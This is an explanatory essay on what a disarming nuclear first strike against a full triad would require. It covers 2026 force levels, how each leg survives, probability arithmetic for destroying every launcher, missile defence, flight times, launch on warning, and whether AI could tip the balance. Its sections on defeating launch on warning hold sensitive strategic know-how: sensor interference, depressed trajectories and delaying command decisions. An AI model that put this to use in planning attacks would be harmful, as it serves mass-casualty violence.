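# What a disarming first strike against a full nuclear triad would require

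## What a disarming first strike is and what it would have to destroy

A disarming first strike is an attack meant to leave a nuclear-armed state unable to retaliate with damage the attacker would find unacceptable. Strategists also call it a splendid first strike. No state has ever attempted one. It would target the opponent's missiles, submarines and bombers, as well as the leaders who would order their use and the communication links that would carry those orders. Targeting nuclear forces and their command, rather than cities, is called counterforce.

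Some counterforce plans aim only at damage limitation, which means reducing the harm that retaliation would do without claiming to prevent it. In *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016), Glaser and Fetter describe an attacker that strikes the opponent's command and control and its nuclear forces on land and at sea, then uses missile defences against whatever the opponent still launches. A disarming strike would use the same means but would need far better results. Kristensen and Korda estimate in *World nuclear forces* (2026), the yearly survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, that Russia has about 1,796 warheads on missiles and at bomber bases. Destroying 95 percent of them would be a remarkable success at damage limitation, but it would fail as a disarming strike because about 90 warheads would remain for use against the attacker's cities.

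Numerical superiority is also different from the ability to carry out a disarming strike. Britain normally has one submarine at sea, carrying about 40 warheads. Russia has a stockpile of 4,400 warheads, more than a hundred times as many, but they don't help it find the submarine.

A disarming strike also differs from a limited counterforce strike, in which a state hits a few military targets, perhaps one airfield or missile base, and deliberately leaves the opponent with most of its arsenal, hoping it will choose to stop. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the US under secretary of war for policy, spoke of "rationally employable, limited options" for managing escalation in a war between great powers, in remarks quoted by Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. A disarming strike has to work even if the opponent is determined to fire back with everything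 that remains.

### Second-strike capability and the meaning of "unacceptable"

A disarming first strike would have to destroy the victim's second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing a first strike. When two states both have this capability, neither can escape destruction by striking first, a condition called mutual assured destruction (MAD). Second-strike capability depends on the residual force, meaning the weapons that survive the attack and can still receive an order to launch.

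In the early 1960s Robert McNamara, then US secretary of defense, based the required size of a residual force on the damage it could do in retaliation. "Assured destruction" meant being able to destroy 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, which US analysts calculated would take 200 warheads of one megaton each. (A megaton equals the explosive energy of a million tons of TNT, about 65 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.) Glaser and Fetter explain that the figure largely marked the point at which more warheads would add little destruction, and that nobody had derived it from what Soviet leaders would tolerate. It also rested mainly on blast and left out fire. Later estimates that included fire found that about 70 one-megaton weapons would kill a fifth of the Soviet population, and only 40 would kill a fifth of the American population.

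McNamara could use a high threshold because he was arguing that damage limitation would fail, and the United States could not push Soviet retaliation below even that level. The same threshold is a poor test of whether a disarming strike would succeed. In 2016 China had about 45 missiles able to reach American cities. By the Cold War threshold, the United States needed to destroy only about half of them to deny China assured destruction, and Glaser and Fetter judged this well within its power. But it is hard to imagine a president accepting the risk from the twenty or so that remained. If a leader considers the loss of a single large city too much, the surviving force has to be zero or very close to it, or missile defences have to stop what is left.

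### The three legs and how each survives

A triad is a nuclear force divided among land-based missiles, ballistic missile submarines and bombers. The United States has kept one since the early 1960s. A triad is expensive because each leg needs its own bases, crews and industry. Strategists usually justify the expense on the grounds that each leg is protected in a different way. For example, a sensor that made submarines easy to find would not make missiles in hardened silos any easier to destroy.

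A silo is an underground shaft that holds a missile and is hardened with steel and concrete to withstand anything but a very close nuclear explosion. Satellites photograph silos during construction, so an attacker knows where they are, but it must aim at least one accurate warhead at each. The owner may also try to fire the missiles before those warheads arrive, which is known as launch on warning.

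Ballistic missile submarines survive because an attacker does not know where they are. They carry long-range nuclear missiles and hide in deep water for weeks or months at a time, but they have little protection against a nuclear weapon that explodes nearby. Road-mobile launchers also rely on concealment. These large vehicles carry and fire ballistic missiles, and they can leave their garrisons to hide in forests, tunnels or ordinary traffic. They belong to the land-based leg of the triad, but an attacker has to treat them differently from silos, because accuracy does not help against a vehicle that has moved.

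Bombers on the ground are soft targets at airfields whose locations are well known. To survive, their crews need enough warning to take off and get clear before the first warheads land. Once in the air, a bomber can wait or turn back, unlike a missile.

### The forces in 2026

The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. The warhead count for each leg includes stored warheads that the state could load onto it, and all the counts are somewhat uncertain.

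| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 400 launchers, 800 warheads | 324 launchers, 1,092 warheads | 475 launchers, 409 warheads |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 14 boats, 280 launchers, 1,895 warheads | 13 boats, 208 launchers, 928 warheads | 6 boats, 72 launchers, 72 warheads |
| Nuclear bombers | 65 aircraft, 805 warheads | 60 aircraft, 586 warheads | 20 aircraft, 20 warheads |
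| Warheads on missiles or at operational bases | 1,770 | 1,796 | perhaps 34 |
| Whole military stockpile, including shorter-range weapons | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |

The land-based row combines missiles in silos with missiles on road-mobile launchers. All 400 American missiles are in silos, though a commission set up by Congress urged the United States in 2023 to consider adding road-mobile ones, as Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) note in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*. Russia has about 198 of its 324 intercontinental missiles on road-mobile launchers. China has about 132 of its 475 on such launchers, as well as some 300 mobile launchers for the DF-26, a shorter-range missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Perhaps a third of the DF-26 launchers have a nuclear role, and an attacker would need to identify those or attack them all.

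China's silos pose a similar puzzle. China has built about 320 silos for one new type of missile, the DF-31B, but Kristensen and Korda assign only 150 warheads to them. According to the Pentagon, China has put missiles into more than 100 of the silos in its three new fields. Unless the attacker can tell a full silo from an empty one, it has to target them all. The growth has also been fast. In 2016, Glaser and Fetter worked from a forecast that China would have slightly more than 100 intercontinental missiles by 2030.

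From 2011 until 5 February 2026, the New START treaty limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all, deployed or not. Now, for the first time since 1972, no treaty limits the two countries' strategic weapons. *The Aftermath*, by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, estimates that their deployed arsenals could nearly double if both loaded every launcher to the maximum, though the Federation thinks this is highly unlikely. More realistically, the United States could add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months and, with much more difficulty, up to 400 to its silo missiles. Russia could add about 400 on land and 200 to 300 at sea.

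If both sides add warheads to their existing missiles, the number of targets an attacker has to hit stays the same. But each missile that survives the strike can do more harm if it carries eight warheads instead of four. The attacker also has more warheads to aim, so the net effect on a disarming strike is not obvious.

The treaty also gave each country information about the other's nuclear forces. Kristensen and colleagues count 328 on-site inspections and 25,017 notifications exchanged under it before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. No replacement is in sight. In *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit*, Cole (2026) reports that the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but that China avoided any commitment to three-way arms negotiations.

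Most of the other nuclear-armed states have fewer legs. Britain has only submarines. France has submarines and aircraft but no land-based missiles. Pakistan has aircraft and land-based missiles but has not yet deployed its submarine-launched cruise missile. North Korea relies on land-based missiles; it has flight-tested missiles meant for submarines, but Kristensen and Korda think none of them are operational. Israel, which publishes nothing about its arsenal, probably has aircraft, land-based missiles and a few nuclear cruise missiles on diesel-electric submarines. India comes nearest to a full triad. It has aircraft and land-based missiles, and may now occasionally send about a dozen warheads to sea on a single submarine.

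### Day-to-day and generated alert

The number of forces hidden at a given time depends on the alert level, so a table of forces does not show it. Day-to-day alert is the normal peacetime posture. Generated alert is the raised posture, in which submarines have put to sea, mobile launchers have left their garrisons and bombers have dispersed.

Generation adds little to the American silo missiles, which are ready at all times. Two of the 14 submarines are usually in long-term maintenance, and one or two more are in shorter repair. In harbour, these are as easy to hit as any ship, although submarines at sea are the hardest part of the triad to find. The bombers are not kept loaded with nuclear weapons. The air force took them off alert in 1992, and the Federation of American Scientists estimates that loading them from the stores at their bases would take days or weeks. A surprise attack on a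 handful of airfields could therefore catch most of the bombers on the ground, but two weeks into a crisis they might be gone. Every April the air force practises generating its B-52s in an exercise at Minot, North Dakota.

The gap between the two postures is wider in China. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) believe that China stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers (*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*). There are signs that this is changing. US officials have told them that Chinese submarines carry nuclear weapons on patrol, though this is unconfirmed, and some mobile units may receive warheads during exercises. If the storage estimate is right, an attacker who struck without warning would face very few Chinese weapons ready to fire. If China had already readied its forces, the attacker could face several hundred, many of them on vehicles in unknown locations.

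A nuclear force is most vulnerable at peacetime alert levels, when an attacker has the least reason to take the enormous risk of a first strike. A government would be more tempted to strike during a crisis or a conventional war, but by then the other side has probably begun to move its submarines, launchers and bombers. Any estimate that assumes the whole force is in its peacetime positions is therefore close to the best case for the attacker.

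### The question AI raises

For most of the nuclear age these obstacles looked permanent, at least for an attack on a large force. Some writers now think that a lead in artificial intelligence could remove them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people, could use sensors to locate an adversary's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny autonomous drones to disable them. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, take the claim seriously but are unsure of it. They argue that nobody can hack the weapons directly, because they are technically simple and not networked, and that physics limits how much usable sound from a submarine travels through churning seawater, however capable the system listening for it. They concede that the systems which transmit launch orders might be open to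 cyberattack. They also expect a threatened state to respond, for instance by giving more people the authority to launch or by building a "dead hand" that fires automatically, despite the grave risk of accident. Perry World House adds that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, whatever it can do. The disagreement is partly about how capable AI will become and partly about silos, seawater, trucks and runways, on which there is a good deal of evidence.

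## The argument that every requirement must be met at once

Many people who doubt that AI could make a disarming strike possible accept that it may help with some of the tasks. Their doubt concerns the combination, because an attacker would have to complete every task in one attack. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. One surviving submarine, or a few surviving missiles, could do unacceptable damage.
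2. The parts of a triad survive by different means, so a method that defeats one part does not defeat the others.
3. An attacker must therefore defeat every means of survival together, before whatever is left can fire.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made a version of this argument in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice group that runs a podcast. Winter-Levy said an attacker would need to be close to 100 percent certain of hitting submarines, mobile launchers and silos all at once, and could never rehearse on the real targets.

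The claim about one submarine is easy to defend, even though Winter-Levy's figure of as many as 200 warheads per boat is too high for an American one today. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, each boat can carry up to 20 missiles with up to eight warheads each, or 160 in total. The usual load is about 90. Governments may differ over how much damage is unacceptable, but hardly any would accept the damage from 90 warheads.

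The claim about a few missiles needs qualifying, because a weapon that survives must still reach its target. In the late 1950s the journalist Richard Rovere wrote that the Soviet Union would be insane to attack even if it had ten thousand warheads and missiles and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter (1958), a strategist at the RAND Corporation, objected in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would arrive. He estimated the chance that one of those bombers would survive so large an attack at about one in a million, even in a very strong shelter.

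The official American case for a triad has long included the idea that the legs protect one another. In 1983 the Scowcroft Commission, a presidential panel on the country's strategic forces, argued that several kinds of force make an enemy solve several different problems, according to excerpts republished by the National Institute for Public Policy (2024). If the Soviet Union had faced only submarines, it could have put all its research into hunting them, and it would have gained more from success.

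But the same means of attack can sometimes work against different means of survival. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that advances in computing have undercut hardening by making weapons more accurate, and concealment by improving sensors. If they are right, progress in computing can weaken several legs together, although the attacker still has to build a working system against each.

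The columnist Joseph Alsop made a similar argument when he called a Soviet attacker's problem "astronomically difficult", because the attacker would have to hit at least 400 American bomber bases in NATO countries, and many more elsewhere, in a very short time. Wohlstetter answered that Alsop had overcounted the bases by more than a factor of ten, and that a great power could afford to fire a thousand missiles anyway. A long list of targets is not a great obstacle if each one is cheap and easy to hit, so the argument depends on which targets are on the list and how hard each one is to hit.

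### Pimpale's six requirements

A recent list comes from a writer who thinks AI could overcome it. Govind Pimpale is a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. According to Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an attacker must do six things simultaneously:

- suppress launch on warning, by using weapons that arrive very fast or by disabling the warning system
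- locate the submarines and destroy them all within minutes
- locate and destroy the mobile launchers
- destroy all the silos
- defend against the missiles that survive
- overcome the nuclear taboo, meaning the reluctance of leaders to use nuclear weapons at all

Pimpale accepts that these requirements have preserved deterrence so far, but thinks this is because meeting them is too expensive. Pimpale expects AI to reduce the cost sharply by the mid-2030s.

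The six requirements differ in kind. Three call for destroying particular weapons, though bombers are not on the list. Suppressing launch on warning matters mostly because it gives the attacker time to reach the silos. Overcoming the taboo depends on political will, though Pimpale thinks technology also matters, because very accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads and might cut deaths from millions to tens of thousands. Missile defence is an even odder requirement, because Pimpale says that a stronger defence allows a less thorough first strike.

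The list of requirements also depends on the circumstances. In a longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale considers an attack out of the blue on a force at day-to-day alert. The attacker then has only two hard tasks, finding the few submarines at sea and hitting everything else before the victim can launch. If the victim dispersed its mobile launchers in a crisis, the attacker would have to find those too.

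### Multiplying the chances

Suppose that an attacker must meet five requirements, has a 0.9 chance of meeting each, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance of meeting all five is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 0.59. If a breakthrough makes one requirement certain to be met, that chance rises only to about 0.66, because each of the other four still has a 0.9 chance. Raising the chance for each of the five to 0.99 brings the chance of meeting them all to about 0.95.

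The chance that a disarming strike succeeds cannot be higher than the chance of meeting its hardest requirement. If an attacker is certain to meet four requirements and has a 50 percent chance of meeting the fifth, the strike has a 50 percent chance of success. A large advance in missile accuracy, for example, may therefore do almost nothing for an attacker who cannot find submarines, while a modest advance in finding them could help considerably.

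These figures illustrate how the chances combine and are not estimates for a real attack. If meeting one requirement makes meeting the others more likely, the combined chance is higher than 0.59. The number of requirements also depends partly on how the analyst divides the task. An analyst could split "locate and destroy the submarines" into two steps, give each a 0.9 chance, and lower the combined chance without any new information about the submarines. To avoid this, the analyst has to estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance of destroying a submarine whose position is already known should then be much closer to 1.

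Counting individual weapons avoids some of this arbitrariness and sets a severe standard. Suppose that an attacker must destroy 400 launchers, the number of missiles the United States has in silos, and that the fate of each is independent of the rest. For a 90 percent chance that none survives, the attacker must destroy each launcher with a probability of about 0.9997, which allows roughly one failure in 3,800 attempts.

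### Share destroyed, expected survivors and the chance of none

People discussing first strikes often confuse three quantities: the share of the force that the attack destroys, the average number of weapons that survive, and the probability that none survives. They compare as follows for the same 400 launchers.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors | Probability of no survivors |
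|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | effectively zero |
| 99% | 4 | 1.8% |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 99.974% | 0.1 | 90% |

A first strike expected to destroy 99 percent of the enemy's missiles could still have less than one chance in fifty of preventing retaliation. Even when the expected number of surviving launchers is only 0.4, at least one survives in a third of cases.

For an attacker trying to limit damage, the relevant figure is the average number of weapons that survive, but a disarming strike depends on the chance that none do. Even if the expected number of survivors falls from 40 to four, that chance is only about 2 percent. China's deterrent has long relied on an attacker's doubt that a strike would destroy every weapon. Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, calls this "first strike uncertainty", meaning that the other side must never be confident of a completely successful disarming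 strike. How much doubt is enough to deter is a separate and harder question.

The way a state distributes its warheads also affects the chance that none survive, even when the average number of survivors is the same. Suppose one state has 900 warheads on ten submarines, 90 to a boat, and another has 900 on separate launchers. An attacker who destroys each submarine or launcher with probability 0.99 should expect nine surviving warheads in both cases. Yet the chance that nothing survives is 90 percent against the submarines and about one in 8,500 against the launchers. If any submarine survives, the attacker faces at least 90 warheads, so attacking the submarines carries a small chance of disaster, while attacking the launchers brings near-certain but lesser damage.

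The Scowcroft Commission, arguing on different grounds, wanted the United States, over time, to spread a given number of land-based warheads over more launchers, so that each target would be worth less to an attacker.

### Several ways to stop one weapon

Pimpale lists interception among the things an attacker must do, whereas Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three separate ways to undermine a second strike: destroying the whole arsenal, disabling the command network, or building missile defences good enough to blunt retaliation. Following a single weapon from its launcher to its target makes it easier to see how the two accounts fit together.

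Wohlstetter listed the requirements from the defender's side. A retaliatory weapon, he wrote, has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences, and destroy its target despite any shelters. A system "must get over all six" hurdles. He was warning that American retaliation was less assured than people thought. The same list is encouraging for an attacker, who can defeat a weapon by stopping it at just one of them.

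The word "conjunctive", which describes a task that succeeds only if every part of it succeeds, is therefore right about the force as a whole and wrong about each weapon in it. The attacker has to stop every weapon, but can stop any given weapon by destroying it, by keeping the launch order from reaching it, or by intercepting it. A weapon delivers its warhead only if the attacker fails in all three ways:

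chance that a weapon delivers = *s* × *o* × *l*

Here *s* is the chance that a weapon survives the strike, *o* is the chance that a surviving weapon receives an order and launches, and *l* is the chance that a launched warhead leaks through the defences. If there are *N* single-warhead weapons and their outcomes are independent, the expected number of arrivals is *N* × *s* × *o* × *l*, and the chance of no arrivals is (1 − *s* × *o* × *l*) raised to the power *N*.

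Suppose the strike destroys 99 percent of the same 400 launchers, which carry one warhead each, every survivor receives its order, and defences intercept 80 percent of the warheads launched. Each warhead then has a 0.01 × 1 × 0.2, or 0.002, chance of arriving. On average 0.8 warheads arrive, and the chance that none does is about 45 percent. Without defences, that chance would be 1.8 percent. Against the whole force of 400, the same defences would let through 80 warheads on average, so a defence that is nearly useless alone can add a great deal after a good first strike. The attacker still has about a 55 percent chance of losing at least one city or base.

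The 80 percent assumption is plausible for one warhead without decoys. Pimpale's longer study gives each of today's American interceptors a 55 percent chance of stopping a warhead, so two independent shots would stop it about 80 percent of the time.

### When one capability can stand in for another

Halving any one of the three chances in the formula has the same effect. If an attacker wants a 90 percent chance that no warheads arrive from 400 single-warhead launchers, and all the surviving launchers receive their orders, a strike that destroys 90 percent of the launchers requires defences that intercept 99.7 percent of the remaining warheads. The required interception rate falls to 97.4 percent if the strike destroys 99 percent of the launchers, and to 74 percent if it destroys 99.9 percent.

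Podvig (2009), an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, argued that a missile defence must offer absolute certainty to be truly effective, because even a small probability that a warhead gets through makes a nuclear threat credible. He is close to right about a defence acting alone against 400 warheads, which would need a 99.97 percent chance of intercepting each one to have a 90 percent chance of stopping them all. A very good first strike would make the required interception rate far lower, but by Podvig's reasoning the remaining 10 percent risk that a warhead gets through might still deter the attacker.

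One capability can substitute for another only if both work against the same weapons. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that Russia has about 892 deployed warheads on land-based missiles, 704 on submarine missiles and 200 at bomber bases. Even a perfect method of destroying silos and mobile launchers would therefore leave about 900 warheads untouched. Missile defence can in principle act on ballistic missiles from both land and sea, and Pimpale's longer study treats it as what makes a disarming strike viable, but it would not stop a bomb smuggled into the country.

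Interception is also a poor replacement for finding submarines. If one boat with 90 warheads escapes and launches them all, defences that stop 80 percent still let through 18 on average. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping all 90, the defences would need an almost 99.9 percent chance of stopping each one.

Pimpale counts 44 American interceptors, enough for eleven shots at each of four warheads but only about one at each of forty. If each shot has a 55 percent chance of success, some 17 of the forty would get through. A weaker first strike therefore leaves the attacker with more warheads to stop and fewer interceptors to use against each. *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) treats the chance of detecting, tracking and correctly classifying a warhead separately from the chance that an interceptor destroys it. If the sensors miss one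 warhead in twenty, the defence cannot stop more than 95 percent, however many interceptors it has.

An attacker that cannot destroy every weapon quickly enough can gain time by attacking the command system. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that an attacker would struggle to block the launch order permanently, because the people and links that carry it are so redundant. But the attacker might delay decisions for minutes or hours and use that time to hunt down the remaining weapons. The essay considers destroying the forces unlikely to succeed alone, but finds a combination of a partial strike and missile defence plausible. A delay helps most against weapons that the attacker has located but has not yet had time to hit. Two extra hours may help very little against a submarine that the attacker cannot find.

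## Striking everywhere at once: timing and warning

An attacker able to destroy every leg of a triad could still fail if it destroyed them at different times. Once the first warheads explode, the victim knows it is at war and can launch its silo missiles within minutes. Before that, it may have tactical warning, meaning evidence that an attack is under way, such as a satellite detecting missile launches. It may also have had strategic warning, meaning evidence that an attack may be coming, such as an unusual number of submarines leaving port.

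### How long the missiles take

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A submarine can fire from much closer. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed Trajectory SLBMs*, calculated flight times for the American Trident II submarine missile. It takes about 29 minutes to fly 7,400 kilometres and about 12.5 minutes to fly 1,850 kilometres. On a depressed trajectory, which is lower and flatter than usual, it can fly 1,850 kilometres in about seven minutes and 3,000 kilometres in nine or ten.

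Missiles are much less accurate on a low path. Gronlund and Wright estimated that the impact points would spread about 130 metres along the line of flight on an ordinary trajectory at full range, but roughly one to seven kilometres on the low paths at the shorter range. That is accurate enough for attacking parked aircraft but far too inaccurate for attacking a silo, unless the warhead can steer itself as it comes down. In any case, the CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) judged that Soviet submarines would probably use standard trajectories.

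### Launching together or arriving together

The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), chaired by Brent Scowcroft, saw that these unequal flight times would force a Soviet attacker to choose between launching all its missiles at once and having them all arrive at once. Only the Soviet Union's land-based missiles were accurate enough to destroy American silos, but missiles from submarines near the coast could hit bomber bases much sooner. The two schedules below use round flight times of 30 minutes for the land-based missiles and 12 minutes for the submarine missiles.

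| Minute | Everything launches together | Everything arrives together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Land-based and submarine missiles lift off | Land-based missiles lift off |
| 4 | First alert reaches the victim's commanders | First alert reaches the victim's commanders |
| 12 | Submarine missiles hit the bomber bases | Bombers on alert are already leaving |
| 18 | Silos are still intact, six minutes after the first explosions | Submarine missiles lift off |
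| 30 | Land-based missiles reach the silos | Warheads reach the silos and half-empty bomber bases |

If the attacker launches all its missiles at once, the first explosions come 18 minutes before the victim loses its silos. The Commission thought the Soviet Union could have no confidence that the United States would hold its fire during those minutes. It insisted that the president would be launching after nuclear weapons had already exploded on American soil, not on the strength of a radar warning alone. If the missiles are instead timed to arrive together, most of the alert bombers escape. The Commission concluded that having both bombers and silo missiles made each safer than it would be alone.

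Faster submarine missiles do not solve the attacker's problem. If they arrive in 7 minutes instead of 12, they hit the bomber bases sooner, but the gap before the silos are hit grows from 18 minutes to 23.

Two changes have weakened the dilemma since 1983. The United States no longer keeps bombers loaded and ready to take off, so in peacetime an attacker who chose simultaneous arrival would lose little by giving the air bases half an hour's notice. Submarine missiles have also become more accurate, and the Commission expected them to threaten hardened targets by the 1990s. An attacker that can hit silos from the sea can try to strike every target on land within about 12 minutes, but it needs many warheads on submarines close to the victim's coast. In 2006 Lieber and Press imagined such an American strike on Russia, but it called for more than the usual eight or nine submarines at sea, with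 land-based missiles following a few minutes behind, as Pimpale notes in the longer study.

Bombers and cruise missiles take hours to reach their targets, but a low-flying cruise missile is hard to see on radar, and its engine is too cool for today's warning satellites to detect. If nobody notices the missile, the victim gets no tactical warning, but the chance that somebody will notice it grows with the length of the flight.

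### Launch on warning, minute by minute

To launch on warning, a state has to complete several steps in order:

1. **Detection.** Infrared satellites pick up the heat of the rocket motors. China's can reportedly do so within about 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes, according to Erickson (2025), summarising the Pentagon's latest annual report on China.
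2. **Confirmation.** Ground radars track the warheads themselves, but only after they rise above the horizon. The first American early-warning radars gave about 15 minutes' notice, which is half the flight time of an intercontinental missile.
3. **Assessment.** Officers judge whether the alarm is real, how large the attack is and where it is heading.
4. **Decision.** The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites estimates that the US president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, leaves "at best 2-3 minutes" for weighing options.
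5. **Order and launch.** Crews authenticate the order and turn their keys. This took under five minutes with the old Minuteman II, according to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *Launching Missiles*. The missile must then get clear of the explosions. A 1975 study for the RAND Corporation, which the National Security Archive (2019) has published, allowed about seven minutes from the president's decision until Minuteman missiles reached high altitude.

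If the warheads land at minute 30 and the defender's missiles need seven minutes to get away, the leader must decide by minute 23. Waiting for radar confirmation at minute 15 leaves only eight minutes for assessment and decision. Acting on satellite warning alone would leave about 19 minutes, but the leader would have no second source to check it against.

If a submarine missile lands at minute 12, the leader has to decide by minute five, about a minute after the first alert. If it lands at minute seven, the leader would have to decide at the moment it was launched. This estimate is rough because it combines Chinese detection times with American launch times, but Gronlund and Wright reached a similar answer. They estimated that a state would need about ten minutes to launch its land-based missiles in response to a submarine attack, even if it spent no time on the decision and probably went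 without radar confirmation. Launch on warning is therefore feasible but rushed against missiles from another continent, and barely feasible against accurate missiles fired from close to the coast.

### What the United States, Russia and China would do

The United States can launch its missiles on warning of an attack but has never promised to do so or not to. In 1960 the National Security Council's planning board advised waiting until a bomb had exploded, because ballistic missiles cannot be recalled. By 1968 a Strategic Air Command history was calling launch on warning the best military answer to Soviet submarine-launched missiles, and the Carter and Reagan administrations wrote the option into the war plan. A 1981 Reagan directive nevertheless kept the policy of not relying on it, while leaving Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty as to how we might actually respond". In 1997 a White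 House official said that American policy was to confirm an attack by actual detonations before retaliating.

Pimpale thinks this is probably still the policy. But *The End of Nuclear Warfighting* (Blair, Sleight and Foley, 2018) describes American forces as configured and "operationally inclined" to fire first or on warning, whatever the doctrine. Both views may be right, since a president who intends to wait would still hear the case for firing at once from advisers working within a system built for speed.

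Soviet planners relied less on launch on warning than the Americans did. They trusted their silos and mobile launchers to survive, and their geography meant that radar would confirm an attack very late. In 2024 Vladimir Putin announced a policy under which Russia might use nuclear weapons if it had reliable information that a massive air and space attack had been launched and was crossing its border. Russia's practice may differ from this policy. When Pimpale wrote, Russia had six of the ten new warning satellites it planned.

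China is moving towards launch on warning, which the Pentagon calls early-warning counterstrike. It has built large radars and put infrared satellites into orbit. The Washington Times (2025) reported that China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024, and that the Pentagon took this as a sign that China could launch many silo missiles rapidly. The Pentagon expects China to keep training for this for the rest of the decade.

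A missile cannot be launched in retaliation within minutes if its warhead is in storage, as nearly all of China's warheads are thought to be. Kristensen and colleagues think Xi Jinping's purge of senior officers, including leaders of the rocket force, makes him unlikely to hand warheads over to the military in normal times. China may therefore have the sensors and the loaded silos for launch on warning well before it keeps warheads on the missiles. An attacker could not be sure whether the warheads were already mounted.

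### Could an attacker defeat launch on warning?

Pimpale argues that an attacker could destroy a country's nuclear weapons before that country could launch them, and that this part of a disarming strike depends least on AI. The defender has to complete each step of its response in order, so a long enough delay at any step would prevent it from launching in time. Missiles fired from close range leave less time to respond, and interfering with sensors or disabling them slows the response, since leaders must believe both that the attack is real and that they know who launched it. An attack on the leaders or their communications could add more delay. Lieber and Press doubted that Russia's leaders could take in the information and respond in less than 15 minutes, by which time most of the weapons would be destroyed.

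The argument about time is strong for silos within reach of accurate submarine missiles. The argument about confusion seems weaker, because an attacker who interferes with warning sensors must succeed at the right moment against satellites and radars that work on different principles. Pimpale concedes that if the victim discovered the interference early, it might raise its alert level, and the attacker would have lost the surprise that the rest of the plan depended on.

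AI could also help the side being attacked. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software under development for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. Faster and more reliable assessment would leave leaders more time to decide, but still less than seven minutes if the missile's flight is that short.

The attacker has to be confident that the victim will not fire in time, and the United States has long been deliberately ambiguous about whether it would, to deny an attacker that confidence. If the attacker thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the victim will launch its silo missiles before they are hit, it can put its own chance of destroying the whole force, on the ground and at sea, at no more than 90 percent. Destroying the silo missiles before they launch would still leave the submarines at sea untouched.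 Those submarines were the main reason Gronlund and Wright thought that neither the United States nor the former Soviet states could disarm the other, with or without fast submarine missiles.

### The cost of being ready to fire

A state that relies on launch on warning accepts some risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake. In 1967 a solar flare disabled American warning radars, and commanders briefly took the disruption for Soviet jamming. In 1980, by Pimpale's account, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the US national security adviser, was told by phone in the middle of the night that hundreds of missiles were on their way. He was about a minute from calling President Carter when he heard in a second call that it was a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight reflected off clouds as a missile launch.

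The main American safeguard against false alarms is dual phenomenology, a rule that two sensors of different kinds, normally an infrared satellite and a radar, must both detect an attack. Something that causes a false reading in one, such as a cloud, should not cause one in the other. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, conclude that China probably has no robust rule of this kind. Chinese researchers have concentrated on combining data from many sensors, often with machine learning, to produce a single assessment faster. Richter and Tom worry that officers who receive one confident assessment may be unable to trace it to separate sources. They acknowledge that outsiders cannot know China's procedures with much confidence.

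If a launch-on-warning posture carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistaken launch each year (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one), the chance over fifty years would be about 5 percent. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) has urged the United States to drop launch on warning and take its silo missiles off alert. The case is easier to make for a state with submarines safely at sea, because it could still retaliate after losing its silos. Waiting is much harder for a state that doubts its submarines would survive, and an attacker's progress in finding them could push it to plan for a faster launch.

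### Strategic warning and the surprise attack

An attacker also has to avoid alarming the victim in the days before the last half hour, even though a large strike takes preparation. Extra submarines at sea, bombers being loaded or a run of unannounced missile launches could each look like a prelude to war. States sometimes give notice of missile tests, as China did to the United States and France before it fired an intercontinental missile from Hainan in September 2024, and an unannounced launch stands out more when notice is normal.

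The victim's simplest response to warning is to disperse its forces. Gronlund and Wright noted that American strategic bombers sat on 13 bases in January 1992 but could spread to roughly 75 more in a crisis, giving an attacker nearly seven times as many airfields to hit. Mobile launchers that have left their garrisons are an even worse problem for the attacker. The victim might also strike first. According to the National Security Archive, American commanders assumed by the mid-1950s that strategic warning of a Soviet attack would require them to send their own bombers at once.

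This is why Pimpale considers a strike out of the blue the most feasible kind. Leaders who have seen no crisis may also mistake the first alert for a malfunction. But to look peaceful, the attacker cannot openly send every submarine to sea or load its bombers, so it must attack with something close to its peacetime force. In a crisis it can prepare fully, but its opponent will be far more willing to believe a warning from its sensors.

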